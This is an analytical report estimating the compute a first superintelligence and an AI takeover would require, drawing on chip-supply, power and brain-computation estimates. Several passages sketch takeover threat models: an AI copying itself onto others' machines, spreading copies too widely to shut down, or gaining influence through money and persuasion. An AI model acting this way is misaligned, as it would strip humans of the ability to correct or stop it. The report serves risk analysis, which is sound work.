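# How much computing power a first superintelligence and an AI takeover would need

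## What computing power is, and the two questions about it

An artificial intelligence is a program that needs a machine to run it. The most capable AI systems run in data centres full of specialised chips, and people in the field call the amount of calculation those chips can do computing power, or compute. Some researchers fear that an AI could one day take control of the world from humans, but they disagree about how much the supply of chips would hinder this. Two questions underlie the disagreement. Must the first superintelligence, meaning an AI much better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, run on hardware that humans can build? And how much of that hardware would a takeover need?

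The question about the first superintelligence is whether one can exist on the computers available before it appears. Human industry, perhaps with help from weaker AI, will have built all of those computers, so if no program that fits on them can be superintelligent, no superintelligence will appear. The question about takeover is what an AI could do once it exists, and answering one question does not settle the other. A superintelligence might fit in a single data centre and still fail to overpower eight billion people who have armies, police forces and AI systems of their own. A few hundred million copies of an AI no cleverer than a good engineer might together manage a takeover without any superintelligence. The first question depends on how much hardware one copy of one program needs, while the second depends on how many copies can run at once, and possibly on how much hardware everyone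 else has.

### Operations, memory and the H100

The basic unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition, multiplication or similar step on decimal numbers. A FLOP count measures the size of a job but not how long it takes. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a primer on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares it to a distance, which takes more or less time to cover depending on the vehicle. Speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). A job of 10^18 FLOP (a one followed by eighteen zeros) takes 1,000 seconds on a chip that performs 10^15 FLOP/s, and one second on a thousand such chips if the work splits evenly among them.

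A chip also needs memory, which holds the program's numbers, and connections that carry those numbers to the circuits that do the arithmetic. Memory bandwidth is the maximum rate at which data can move between the memory and those circuits. If it is too low, the circuits sit idle waiting for data, and a faster processor doesn't help. This is why Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* treats arithmetic speed as only half of a fair comparison between chips. Epoch AI is a research group that collects data on AI and its hardware, and it produces many of the public estimates of the world's computing power.

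Chips differ greatly in power, so counts of them are usually converted into a number of Nvidia H100s, the chip that AI companies used most in 2023 and 2024. One H100-equivalent, or H100e, is the computing power of one H100. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of rapid AI progress, puts that at 10^15 FLOP/s, while Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives almost twice as much, 1,979 trillion operations per second. The figures differ because the first counts operations on 16-bit numbers and the second counts operations on 8-bit numbers, and halving the bits roughly doubles a chip's speed. The choice seldom changes a count of H100e, because most chips speed up by about the same factor. A recent Google chip, the TPUv7, performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts a million of them as 2.3 million H100e.

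Real programs reach only part of these theoretical speeds, and Dean assumes 40 percent for training. The H100e also leaves out memory bandwidth, which matters a good deal for running AI programs, as opposed to creating them.

### Training a model and running copies of it

Developers train a modern AI system, or model, by having computers process a very large amount of text and other data and adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to improve its output. Training compute is the total number of operations this takes. Once training ends, anyone who has the file of parameters can run many copies of the model at once. Running compute is the number of operations per second that one copy needs to run at a given speed. Because training compute is a total and running compute is a rate, comparing them requires specifying how long the model runs.

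A common rule of thumb is that training a model takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data, and running it takes two operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes. By this rule, training a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which ten thousand H100s at 40 percent of their rated speed would finish in about 17 days. One copy of the finished model, writing ten tokens a second, needs only 2 × 10^12 FLOP/s, so the same chips at the same 40 percent could do the arithmetic for two million copies at once. A single copy would have to write for about 95,000 years to use as many operations as training did.

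Two million copies is an upper limit, and operators stay below it mainly because of memory bandwidth. To write one token, the hardware must fetch every parameter from memory. At one byte each, the parameters fill 100 gigabytes. One H100 holds only 80, so the model needs two chips, which together can read all the parameters about 67 times a second. A copy running alone can therefore write at most about 67 tokens a second, and it uses less than one percent of the chips' arithmetic capacity. Operators can use more of that capacity by running many copies together, so that each reading of the parameters serves all of them. But each copy also keeps a record of its own task, and those records take up memory and bandwidth too. Epoch AI describes bandwidth as a frequent bottleneck in running AI models, so a count of FLOP/s can overstate how many copies a data centre can run.

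Training a model takes much more computing power than running it, and this difference matters for both questions. A company that has just trained a model already has the chips to run many copies of it. *Transformative AI and Compute* points out that a thief who takes the finished file needs only enough hardware to run it. The same would be true of an AI that copied itself onto someone else's machines.

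Published figures for training compute usually cover only the final training run and leave out the trial runs before it, which can use more. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used about half of its computing power in 2025 for research and training and the other half to run models for its users. In 2024, most of its research and training compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. Inventing a model therefore takes more hardware than training it once, and both take far more than running one copy.

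### Superintelligence, influence and takeover

In this report, a superintelligence is an AI much better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. This is close to the definition used by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the term standard. An AI that proves theorems beyond any mathematician but cannot run a company or win a negotiation falls short of it. So does an AI that only matches a good professional in every field, however many copies of it are at work. A system that thinks like an able person but 50 times faster is harder to classify. It would do a year's work in about a week, and Bostrom counted sufficiently great speed as one form of superintelligence. More chips can run more copies of an AI and, within limits, make it faster. It is less clear whether they can make it think better, and some of the disagreement about hardware comes from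 people having different forms of superintelligence in mind.

A takeover means that an AI, or a group of AIs, gains control over the world that humans cannot reverse. An AI could have a good deal of influence without such control, by earning money, persuading officials or voters, and holding the passwords to important systems. People could still freeze its bank accounts, cancel its passwords or cut its power, as long as they noticed in time and someone still carried out the orders. A takeover begins when these remedies no longer work, perhaps because the AI commands armed force, because people depend on industries that it runs, or because its copies are in too many places for anyone to shut them all down.

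One copy of an AI running on a handful of chips can write a persuasive letter or break into a badly defended server, so gaining some influence takes little computing power. Keeping control of the world for years against organised opposition is a far larger task. Influence may still grow into control, since an AI could buy more hardware and persuade people to help it, but anyone who argues that a small amount of computing power is enough for a takeover has to explain how that growth happens before someone stops it.

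### The world's stock of AI chips

By the end of 2025 chip makers had sold about 20 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). (The number of physical chips was also roughly 20 million, but this is a coincidence, since many were weaker than an H100 and many stronger.) Not all of them were running, because chips take time to reach a data centre and go into service. If the delay is three months, about 16 million H100e were operating at the end of the year, and if six months, about 12 million. The stock had roughly tripled in twelve months. The five AI developers with the most hardware probably used less than half of what was running.

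Sixteen million H100e perform about 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP/s on paper. In mid-2026, Epoch AI listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At Dean's 40 percent utilization, the whole operating stock would perform that many operations in about 22 hours, though in practice nobody could join all the machines together for one job.

Epoch AI's estimates of chip sales are rough, and the top of most ranges is about twice the bottom. The count covers only the five largest designers of AI chips, which makes it somewhat low, but it also includes retired chips, which makes it somewhat high. Neither error matters much, because those five designers account for the large majority of capacity and most of the stock is chips from the last two years.

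The best available figure for late 2026 is an extrapolation. Business Today's *Nvidia after Jensen Huang* cites Bloomberg Economics figures that put Nvidia's chips alone at 18.3 million H100e in the second quarter of the year. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* estimates that Nvidia had supplied about two thirds of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. If that share held, the world total was near 28 million H100e in mid-2026. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that pace, total sales would reach about 40 million H100e by the end of 2026.

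That may be too low. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, shipments of Google's chips doubled between the second and third quarters to 2 million H100e. Nvidia's share has therefore probably fallen, which implies a larger total. In May, Epoch AI expected the stock to nearly triple again during 2026, which would bring it to about 60 million. A range of 40 to 60 million seems fair. In April 2025, Dean forecast 40 million for the end of 2026 and 100 million a year later.

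Growth has slowed since 2023, when the capacity added each quarter grew about sixfold a year. Epoch AI sees some sign of further slowing, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between two generations of chips.

The capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, has grown faster than the H100e count suggests. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li finds that this capacity rose 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while arithmetic capacity rose 2.6-fold. Agents keep long records of their work, so they benefit from the larger memory and faster connections of newer chips. The Russian technology site iXBT gives the details in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Li's measure models how many requests a chip can serve at once when each comes with a record of 262,000 tokens.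 By that measure, one of Nvidia's GB300 chips does the work of eight H200s, the successors to the H100. The measure describes potential, and in a test with a real model the GB300 delivered about half of what the calculation predicted. Epoch AI also expects a smaller gain, about 2.2-fold, from the next generation. Still, Li's figure deserves more weight than the H100e count in estimates of how many AI workers the world's data centres could hold.

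### Four views

People look at much the same stock of chips and reach very different conclusions about a takeover.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Steven Byrnes, a physicist who studies brain-like AI, think that very little computing power is enough. Byrnes has suggested that a human-level AI could run on a single gaming graphics card. Both regard today's models as a wasteful way to produce intelligence, and think a better design could need only a tiny fraction of existing hardware.

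The view that a takeover needs more hardware than people can build draws on arguments like those of Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. He argues that chips are close to their physical limits and that each further step in AI ability requires exponentially more computation. If he is right, human industry will reach the limit of what it can supply before any AI becomes strong enough to overpower everyone else.

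Holden Karnofsky and Ajeya Cotra, who both worked on AI risk at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argue that the chips used to train a human-level AI could then run hundreds of millions of copies of it. They argue that so many copies could threaten humanity even if none of them was a genius. Dean forecasts fewer but faster copies. In that forecast, a leading company could run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027, using 6 percent of its computing power.

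Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard University and OpenAI, has argued that humanity could survive a hostile superintelligence as long as the AI systems on the human side have far more resources. On this view, each side's share of the world's computing power decides the outcome, so an amount that would have been overwhelming in 2025 might be of little use once the defenders have a hundred times as much.

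## Whether the first superintelligence must run on hardware people can make

All four views are about machines that somebody has to build before a superintelligence can use them. A short argument settles who the builders are:

1. Nothing superintelligent exists before the first superintelligence.
2. A program cannot run on hardware that does not exist yet.
3. So the designers and builders of the first superintelligence's hardware were not superintelligent. They were people, perhaps with help from weaker AI.
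4. So the first superintelligence runs on human-buildable compute, meaning hardware that human industry can make and power, with help at most from AI short of superintelligence.

The opening premise is true by the definition of "first", and nobody disputes the second. The conclusion follows from them, so no discovery about AI could overturn it. But an argument this safe establishes little. For example, the Wright brothers built the first powered aeroplane without the help of an earlier one, but nobody could have worked out from that how large an engine they needed.

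The argument leaves open whether a superintelligence is possible, and whether one could run on the chips now in data centres or only on chips that industry might make in thirty years. Human-buildable compute includes both, and the difference between them could be enormous.

### Help from weaker AI

The clause about weaker AI is the loosest part of the argument. An AI that designs chips better than any engineer, but does most other work no better than a person, is not a superintelligence. If such systems designed the world's chips and ran its factories for twenty years, the first superintelligence might run on hardware that no human could have designed or understood, and the conclusion would still be true as stated. The conclusion therefore doesn't imply that the first superintelligence will run on something like an H100.

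How much AI-designed hardware matters to the first superintelligence depends on how long the world spends with AI that is very capable but not yet superintelligent. In Dean's forecast, less than a year separates AI that outdoes human programmers from superintelligence. Dean expects AI to design specialised chips during that year, but with little effect. The average new chip is 2.4 times as efficient as an H100, compared with 2.2 times on the existing trend. Chip improvements are getting harder to find, and Dean expects companies to assign most of their automated researchers to other problems. Hardware that AI invents in the second half of 2027 comes into wide use only in 2028 in the forecast, after the first superintelligence has appeared.

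Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, an article on whether AI could keep improving AI programs without more hardware, allows a few months or years for the step from human-level AI to superintelligence. That is a short time in chip manufacturing. According to Epoch AI, a factory makes an AI chip's circuits about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, even for a design already in production. If progress is this quick, the first superintelligence will run on chips designed mostly by people, but if the step takes decades, it may not, and forecasts based on today's factories will be unreliable.

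The boundary of superintelligence is also vague, and people would disagree about whether a million fast copies of an AI no cleverer than a good scientist had crossed it. The argument applies to whatever crosses the line first, wherever one draws it. But a stricter definition puts the crossing later, when more chips exist. At growth of 2.25-fold to threefold a year in the stock of chips, a three-year delay raises the ceiling by a factor of 11 to 27. Two people who agree on every fact about hardware can therefore give very different ceilings for the first superintelligence if they define it differently.

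The limit applies to the first superintelligence only when it first runs. The system might later design better chips and move to them, although at first it would need factories that people had built to make them. Whether it could ever do without human industry is a harder question.

### What limits the supply of chips

The computing power available at any date is limited by the hardware that industry has built and can power by then. Making an AI chip takes several steps, and output can grow only as fast as the slowest of them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips. It prints circuits onto thin discs of silicon called wafers, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. It then cuts the wafers into pieces called dies. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory that sit beside the die. TSMC joins the die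 and memory into a single unit, a step called advanced packaging.

Packaging and memory have been the bottlenecks in AI chip production. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90 percent of the world's supply of each in 2025, but only about 12 percent of the most advanced dies. Much of the rest of the dies went into products such as PCs and networking equipment. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer* points out that AI chip designers can get more wafers by outbidding those other customers. AI companies already use nearly all of the packaging supply, so getting more requires new capacity. Memory was perhaps the scarcest of all in late 2025, when a Micron executive called the gap between supply and demand the worst in 25 years in the industry.

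The 12 percent figure also means that TSMC and its rivals already produce enough wafers for about eight times as many AI chips. Making that many would require packaging and memory production to catch up, and it would take wafers away from nearly everything else that uses advanced chips.

Dean built the AI 2027 forecast from these same steps. He expected chips to become 1.35 times as efficient each year and factories to make 1.65 times as much chip area, for combined growth of about 2.25-fold a year. He based the factory figure mainly on packaging and memory. TSMC planned to expand packaging 1.6-fold a year, but Dean guessed that it would beat the plan and double capacity, then lowered his figure because each generation of chips is harder to package. Industry estimates that Epoch AI uses put TSMC's packaging capacity at 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000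 a year later, an increase of about 1.9-fold, which is close to the doubling he guessed.

The forecast as a whole has also held up well so far.

| End of year | Dean's figure (April 2025) | Estimate from Epoch AI's data |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 8.5 million H100e | about 7 million sold |
| 2025 | 18 million | about 20 million sold, 12 to 16 million running |
| 2026 | 40 million | 40 to 60 million sold |
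| 2027 | 100 million | 90 to 160 million sold, if yearly additions grow 2.5-fold again |

Dean started from a somewhat higher figure than Epoch AI's but expected slower growth, so these differences partly cancelled out. Dean expected the stock to little more than double in 2025, but it roughly tripled. Dean's figure for the end of 2026 now looks like the bottom of the likely range, and the one for 2027 is also near the low end.

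Wafers will probably matter more after that. Dean expects them to slow growth in chip production to about 1.25-fold a year beyond 2027. Including improvements in the chips themselves, the total computing power added each year would then grow about 1.7-fold annually. Epoch AI also expects advanced wafers to become a more serious bottleneck over the next few years. TSMC is expanding as fast as it considers prudent. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that the company planned to spend up to $56 billion on new capacity in 2026, and that customers were still asking for more.

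### What limits the supply of electricity

Finished chips still need power to run. Dean forecast that the world's AI data centres would need 15 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2025, 29 GW a year later and 62 GW at the end of 2027. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, published its yearly outlook in November 2026. It puts the capacity of all the world's data centres at 120 GW, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, and expects another 120 GW by the end of the decade, three quarters of it for AI. That would add 90 GW for AI in about four years, or a little over 22 GW a year. Dean's forecast requires 33 GW in 2027 alone. The IEA's figure is a projection under governments' stated policies, not a hard limit, but it accounts for shortages. Asianet Newsable's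 *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) quotes the agency as expecting bottlenecks in packaging, memory and power equipment to persist for years.

Connections to the grid are a further obstacle. Developers in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland have planned far more capacity than the local grids can support at their peak, and the IEA does not expect them to build it all. Tom's Hardware reports that a renewable power plant takes one to five years to build, while work on transmission lines can take three to five times as long. Some companies avoid the wait by installing jet engines on site to generate electricity, though these are scarce too. The obstacles have not yet stopped rapid growth, as the 93 large AI sites that the IEA tracks grew from under 2 GW to 17 GW in two years.

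These figures can be used to check bolder projections. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues write in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* that the world is on pace to have about 200 million AI chips by the end of 2028, ten times the number they give for today. A chip draws about 1,000 watts, and Epoch AI reckons that a data centre uses roughly twice as much power as its chips alone. Two hundred million chips would therefore need about 400 GW, but the IEA expects only 240 GW for data centres of every kind in 2030. The projection appears to apply Epoch AI's nine-month doubling time to the total number of chips, although that doubling time describes the computing power sold each quarter.

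The IEA's outlook implies a rough ceiling for 2030. At 550 watts per H100e, Dean's figure for 2027, 90 GW would run about 160 million H100e. But the energy efficiency of leading chips improves by about 40 percent a year, so if companies add the 90 GW evenly from 2027 to 2030, it will run about 290 million H100e. Adding the chips already sold brings the total to around 350 million, about 17 times the stock at the end of 2025. The real number could easily be half or double that.

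Money may run short as well. Epoch AI expects annual spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1 percent of world output. The top developers have been quadrupling their computing power each year, partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Once they can gain little more share, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year for them to keep up that pace. Epoch AI thinks that is feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. The IEA expects about $4 trillion more investment connected with data centres by 2030, which over four years is about $1 trillion a year, roughly what Epoch AI expects the industry to spend in 2026.

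### The ceiling in operations per second

Twenty million H100e at 10^15 FLOP/s each have a combined peak of 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s. At Dean's 40 percent utilization, they would deliver 8 × 10^21 FLOP/s. The total includes chips that buyers had not yet installed, and there may be many of them. AI-focused data centres used 50 percent more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, while the stock of chips sold roughly tripled. Better efficiency explains some of this gap, and uninstalled chips may explain some of the rest. The 40 to 60 million H100e sold by late 2026 have a combined peak of 4 to 6 × 10^22 FLOP/s.

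No developer can use all of this. OpenAI was probably the largest user at the end of 2025, with about 1.7 million H100e by Epoch AI's estimate. If it had put all of those chips into a single training run for 100 days at 40 percent utilization, the run would have used about 6 × 10^27 FLOP, or 12 times as much as Grok 4's training. The whole world's 20 million H100e would have performed about 7 × 10^28 FLOP in the same time. To come near that larger figure, a government would have to take over every data centre, and even then the connections between sites would be far too slow for most training methods. If a single company creates the first superintelligence, it could in practice use only about a tenth of the world's total, though Dean expects the leading company's share to reach 15 to 20 percent by the end of 2027.

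### Why the ceiling does not show the minimum

These figures don't show how much hardware a superintelligence needs. If somebody builds one, it can't need more than the ceiling at that date, but it may need only a millionth as much.

In Dean's forecast, the leading model at the end of 2027 is superintelligent and has about 2 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they would fit in the memory of 25 H100s, while the company that creates the model uses millions of chips for experiments and training. If hardware does hold back the first superintelligence, it is therefore more likely to do so during its development than when it runs. The first superintelligence would probably also need more hardware to run than the minimum possible for a superintelligence. Dean expects the best models to shrink from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion during 2027 even as they become more capable, and nothing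 suggests that 2 trillion is the smallest possible size.

*Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?*, an essay on an online forum, tries to find the minimum directly. Its author imagines that a damaged alien spacecraft reaches the solar system carrying plans for computers and programs to run on them, and asks how powerful a computer people could safely let the programs use. The author is almost certain that a Commodore 64, a home computer of the 1980s, would be safe. Its 64 kilobytes of memory couldn't hold even the 20,000 words of an ordinary person's vocabulary without compression. The author is also almost certain that any of the ten fastest supercomputers of 2023 could run a superintelligence, because even the slowest of them exceeds one well-known estimate of the brain's computation. The supercomputer in this comparison performs 2.4 trillion times as many operations per second as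 the Commodore, and the author admits having no good way to narrow the range.

The lower end of that range is much better supported than the upper end, because it is easy to calculate how many words fit in 64 kilobytes. The claim about supercomputers depends on the brain estimate and on somebody finding a program that uses the hardware as efficiently as the brain uses its own. Still, the supercomputer is small by the standards of 2026. Its 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s equal the peak speed of 60 H100s, although supercomputer ratings usually refer to more precise and slower arithmetic. Matching its memory of about 1,000 terabytes would take nearly 14,000 H100s, which is still less than a thousandth of the chips sold by the end of 2025.

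### What existing chips can already do

AI's results on existing chips are better evidence, because each one shows that a certain amount of hardware was enough for a certain task. Satariano and colleagues report that by May 2026, AI had solved a mathematical problem that experts had failed to solve for 80 years. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, worked with the company's model, Claude, to prove a far more famous conjecture, the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof is 17 million lines long in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it within a day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Alpöge guided the approach but says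 Claude was well ahead by the end.

The proof cannot have used more hardware than Anthropic had. Epoch AI estimates that the company was using about 1.2 million H100e at the end of 2025. If that grew fourfold in 2026, roughly the rate Epoch AI expected in May, Anthropic had about 5 million by the end of the year, or around a tenth of the world's stock. At most, then, a tenth of the world's chips was enough to solve a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for 167 years. The proof probably used only a small part of that, because much of Anthropic's hardware was serving customers or training other models.

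Superintelligence requires much more than mathematics, and in other work the best models are still behind ordinary professionals. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its staff on any task, though two of Anthropic's Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. They had trouble picking out the most important findings and preferred their own output to better work by people.

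This does not show that present chips are too weak, because the fault could also be in the program or the training. A success would have shown that the hardware was adequate. Settling for a first attempt looks like a fault of training, since the same chips could have run a second attempt. The cause of poor judgement about which findings matter is less clear. Better training methods on the same chips might fix it, or it might take larger models and training runs that would need more chips.

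## The view that very little computing power is enough

If present models fall short because of their design, a better design might need far less hardware than they do. Yudkowsky has made the boldest claims of this kind. In 2021 Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, asked him how much people could get out of existing hardware by improving only the software. Yudkowsky replied that a superintelligence could probably run a human-level mind at human speed on a 286, an Intel processor from 1982. He added that he wouldn't be surprised if human programmers eventually managed it on a home computer from 1995, though they might need a hundred or a thousand years to get close.

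Neither remark is a forecast about the first superintelligence. No earlier superintelligence will be there to write its program, and nobody expects people to refine it for a thousand years before running it. Yudkowsky was describing how far below present hardware he thinks the limit lies, and he gave no calculation. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, quotes both remarks and knows of no written argument for either. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is the usual name for AI that matches people at nearly everything.)

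The 286 is almost certainly too limited. Even modest video, at 640 by 480 pixels and 30 frames a second, contains about 9 million pixels a second, while a 286 performed at most about 3 million instructions a second. A program could avoid some of this work by rarely processing the whole scene and otherwise tracking only what moves. The memory limit is harder to work around. A 286 can use at most 16 megabytes, and Byrnes doubts that this could hold what a person needs to know about the world. The chip is also too slow to recompute that knowledge instead of storing it. The 1995 home computer had about as little working memory, although its hard disk held several hundred megabytes.

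Yudkowsky did not think that the existing kind of AI would reach human level just by being made larger. In a discussion with Ngo, he said the success of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had not convinced him that the same design would match a person if it were enlarged to 300 trillion parameters and trained on 10 trillion samples. If a sample is a token, that training run would take about 1.8 × 10^28 FLOP, 36 times as much as Grok 4's. On this view, the wrong program might fail however much hardware it had, even though the right one would need very little.

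### Byrnes's calculation

Byrnes defends a much weaker claim than Yudkowsky's and explains his reasoning. He estimates the computing power needed to run an AI that could invent new science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann, about three years after the method became widely known. In January 2023 he gave a 75 percent chance that one gaming PC with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card would be enough to run it at human speed. He gave an 85 percent chance that a gaming PC on sale in 2033 could run it at a fifth of human speed or faster. The first version could need much more computing power, because the three years give many people time to make the program efficient.

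Byrnes reasons that because the brain produces human-level intelligence, some program must be able to do the same with as much computation as a brain uses. That amount is hard to express in FLOP. Brain cells, or neurons, send each other electrical pulses, called spikes, across junctions called synapses. One way to estimate the brain's computation is to multiply the number of spikes that cross synapses each second by the number of operations a computer would need to reproduce the effect of each one. Byrnes takes this method from a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith and narrows the ranges.

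| | Carlsmith | Byrnes |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses in the brain | 10^14 to 10^15 | 10^14 |
| Spikes per second through each | 0.1 to 1 | 0.1 to 1, probably near 0.1 |
| FLOP per spike | 1 to 100 | 1 |
| Total | 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s | 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s |

Byrnes rejects the higher count of synapses because he traces it to an unexplained number in a neuroscientist's talk and to a calculation that rounded up several times. That calculation also treated all neurons as if they had as many synapses as the large cells of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. His reason for choosing one FLOP per spike is weaker. He cites a model in which the synapses on one important type of neuron mostly carry out simple logical steps (ANDs and ORs), which would take much less than one FLOP each, but he suspects that they do other things too.

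Byrnes also thinks that any estimate based on counting spikes is probably too high, because it measures the computing power needed to simulate the brain's parts, while an AI needs only the brain's method. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers far faster than it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator multiplying them. In a December 2025 update, he adds the example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console with a 3-megahertz processor. A programmer struggled to reproduce it perfectly on a 3-gigahertz PC, which is a thousand times faster, but people in the 1990s played its games on 25-megahertz PCs using cruder imitations. Byrnes suggests that an AI could need about 100 times less computing power by avoiding such detailed simulation, though he says he is offering that number without justification.

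Byrnes therefore regards 10^14 FLOP/s, the top of his range, as a very conservative upper limit. An H100 performs ten times that, and an RTX 4090 performs 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s. The figure depends heavily on a judgement about what synapses do, and Byrnes himself says nobody knows how the cortex works. At 100 FLOP per spike, the same number of spikes would give 10^16 FLOP/s, or ten H100s.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has given a reason to think that estimates based on the human brain might be too high. In a 2018 interview that Byrnes quotes, he notes that people once thought of chess as a severe test of intelligence, yet a program with a "brain" much smaller than an insect's can beat any human at it. The human brain is better suited to science than to chess, but nobody knows how much better. Christiano thinks a mind no cleverer than a crow could conceivably far outdo people at science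 and engineering if it were designed for them.

Byrnes checks the comparison using a superhuman chess network with under 50 million parameters and a honeybee with about a billion synapses. The comparison holds for size but is much less favourable for operations, because such a network examines tens of thousands of positions a second. Chess also has fixed rules and a clear result, which made it easy to build a special program, and science may not allow the same shortcut. Byrnes expects only modest savings, perhaps a factor of two, from leaving out things like the sense of smell, and an uncertain further gain from a design better suited to science.

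### How much a brain remembers

A fast chip is no use if its memory can't hold the AI's knowledge. At one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, an AI would need 100 terabytes, the memory of 1,250 H100s. Byrnes argues that the brain stores less than 100 billion bits (roughly 10 gigabytes), or less than one bit for every thousand synapses.

Byrnes derives this figure from GPT-3. He guesses that its 175 billion parameters could be compressed to about 100 gigabytes, and that they contain 100 times as much information about vocabulary, celebrities, insects and so on as any person knows. One person's knowledge of such things would then take up one gigabyte. He thinks this knowledge occupies about a tenth of the cortex, which gives 10 gigabytes for the whole cortex. As a check, someone who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would also end up with about 10 gigabytes,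 and Byrnes thinks even that rate is rather high.

The brain might still need 100 trillion synapses, because they calculate as well as store information. If a thousand different calculations use the same fact, the brain may need a thousand synapses for it, while a computer can keep one copy and look it up. For example, the part of the cortex that first processes vision probably has to learn to detect edges separately for each small patch of the visual field, whereas a computer can store the method once and apply it everywhere.

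An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory and can read about 1,000 gigabytes a second, so it could read 10 gigabytes a hundred times each second. Byrnes thinks this is very likely enough for thought at human speed.

In June 2024 Byrnes corrected the memory estimate after a reader mentioned Kim Peek, an American said to have memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Even well compressed, the text might take 3 gigabytes or more. Byrnes now says the brain stores less than 100 gigabytes. He left his probabilities unchanged, but the correction matters because 100 gigabytes is four times what the card can hold. The case for a single card therefore depends on another of his arguments, that people use only a small part of their memory at any moment. If an AI did the same, most of its knowledge could stay in the PC's slower main memory until needed. Whether that would work depends on how the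 AI program is organised, which is unknown because nobody has written one yet.

Byrnes lists ways he could be wrong by a factor of a thousand or more. He thinks the most likely is that researchers will miss some important principle that the brain uses and make up for it with brute force. The next most likely is a problem he has not thought of, followed by the possibility that his memory argument is confused and an AI needs 10 to 100 terabytes of memory. He thinks it unlikely that people will settle on a needlessly complicated program, because he expects somebody to simplify it within three years.

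### The gap between the estimates

When Byrnes wrote, 108 people on the forecasting site Metaculus had estimated how much computing power a human-level AI would need five years after its first demonstration. Their median was 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, or 300 H100s, which is 3,000 times his own figure. He found only one forecaster who had argued for such a high number, citing the brain's energy efficiency. He suspects many of the others assumed no important improvement in AI programs. They may also have had an easier target in mind, because the Metaculus question set a much lower standard than matching von Neumann, and an enormous language model might meet it by brute force.

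In theory, the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 could run 200 million human-level AIs by Byrnes's estimate of the computing power each one needs, but only about 67,000 by the Metaculus median. Carlsmith's range for the brain is even wider. These estimates differ so much that the uncertainty about how many chips exist hardly matters.

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) compared computers with the brain and expected cheap machines of the 2020s to have enough power and memory for general human ability. If Byrnes is right, the hardware arrived about on time, but the software needed for that ability did not.

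### Nobody has found the program

Neither Yudkowsky nor Byrnes can point to a design that needs as little hardware as they describe. An objector might say that somebody would have found such a design by now if one existed, given how much companies spend on AI.

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, answers that people sometimes overlook simple, valuable ideas for a long time, such as wheels on suitcases. His main reply is that the human cortex shows that the undiscovered method exists. The cortex consists of about 100 million similar units, so he thinks it runs one fairly uniform learning method. The instructions for building the whole brain must fit in the human genome, which is small. Evolution changed little between chimpanzees and people, yet a single brain design let people invent farming, computers and rockets, none of which their ancestors had needed. Byrnes concludes that intelligence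 has a fairly simple core that language models lack.

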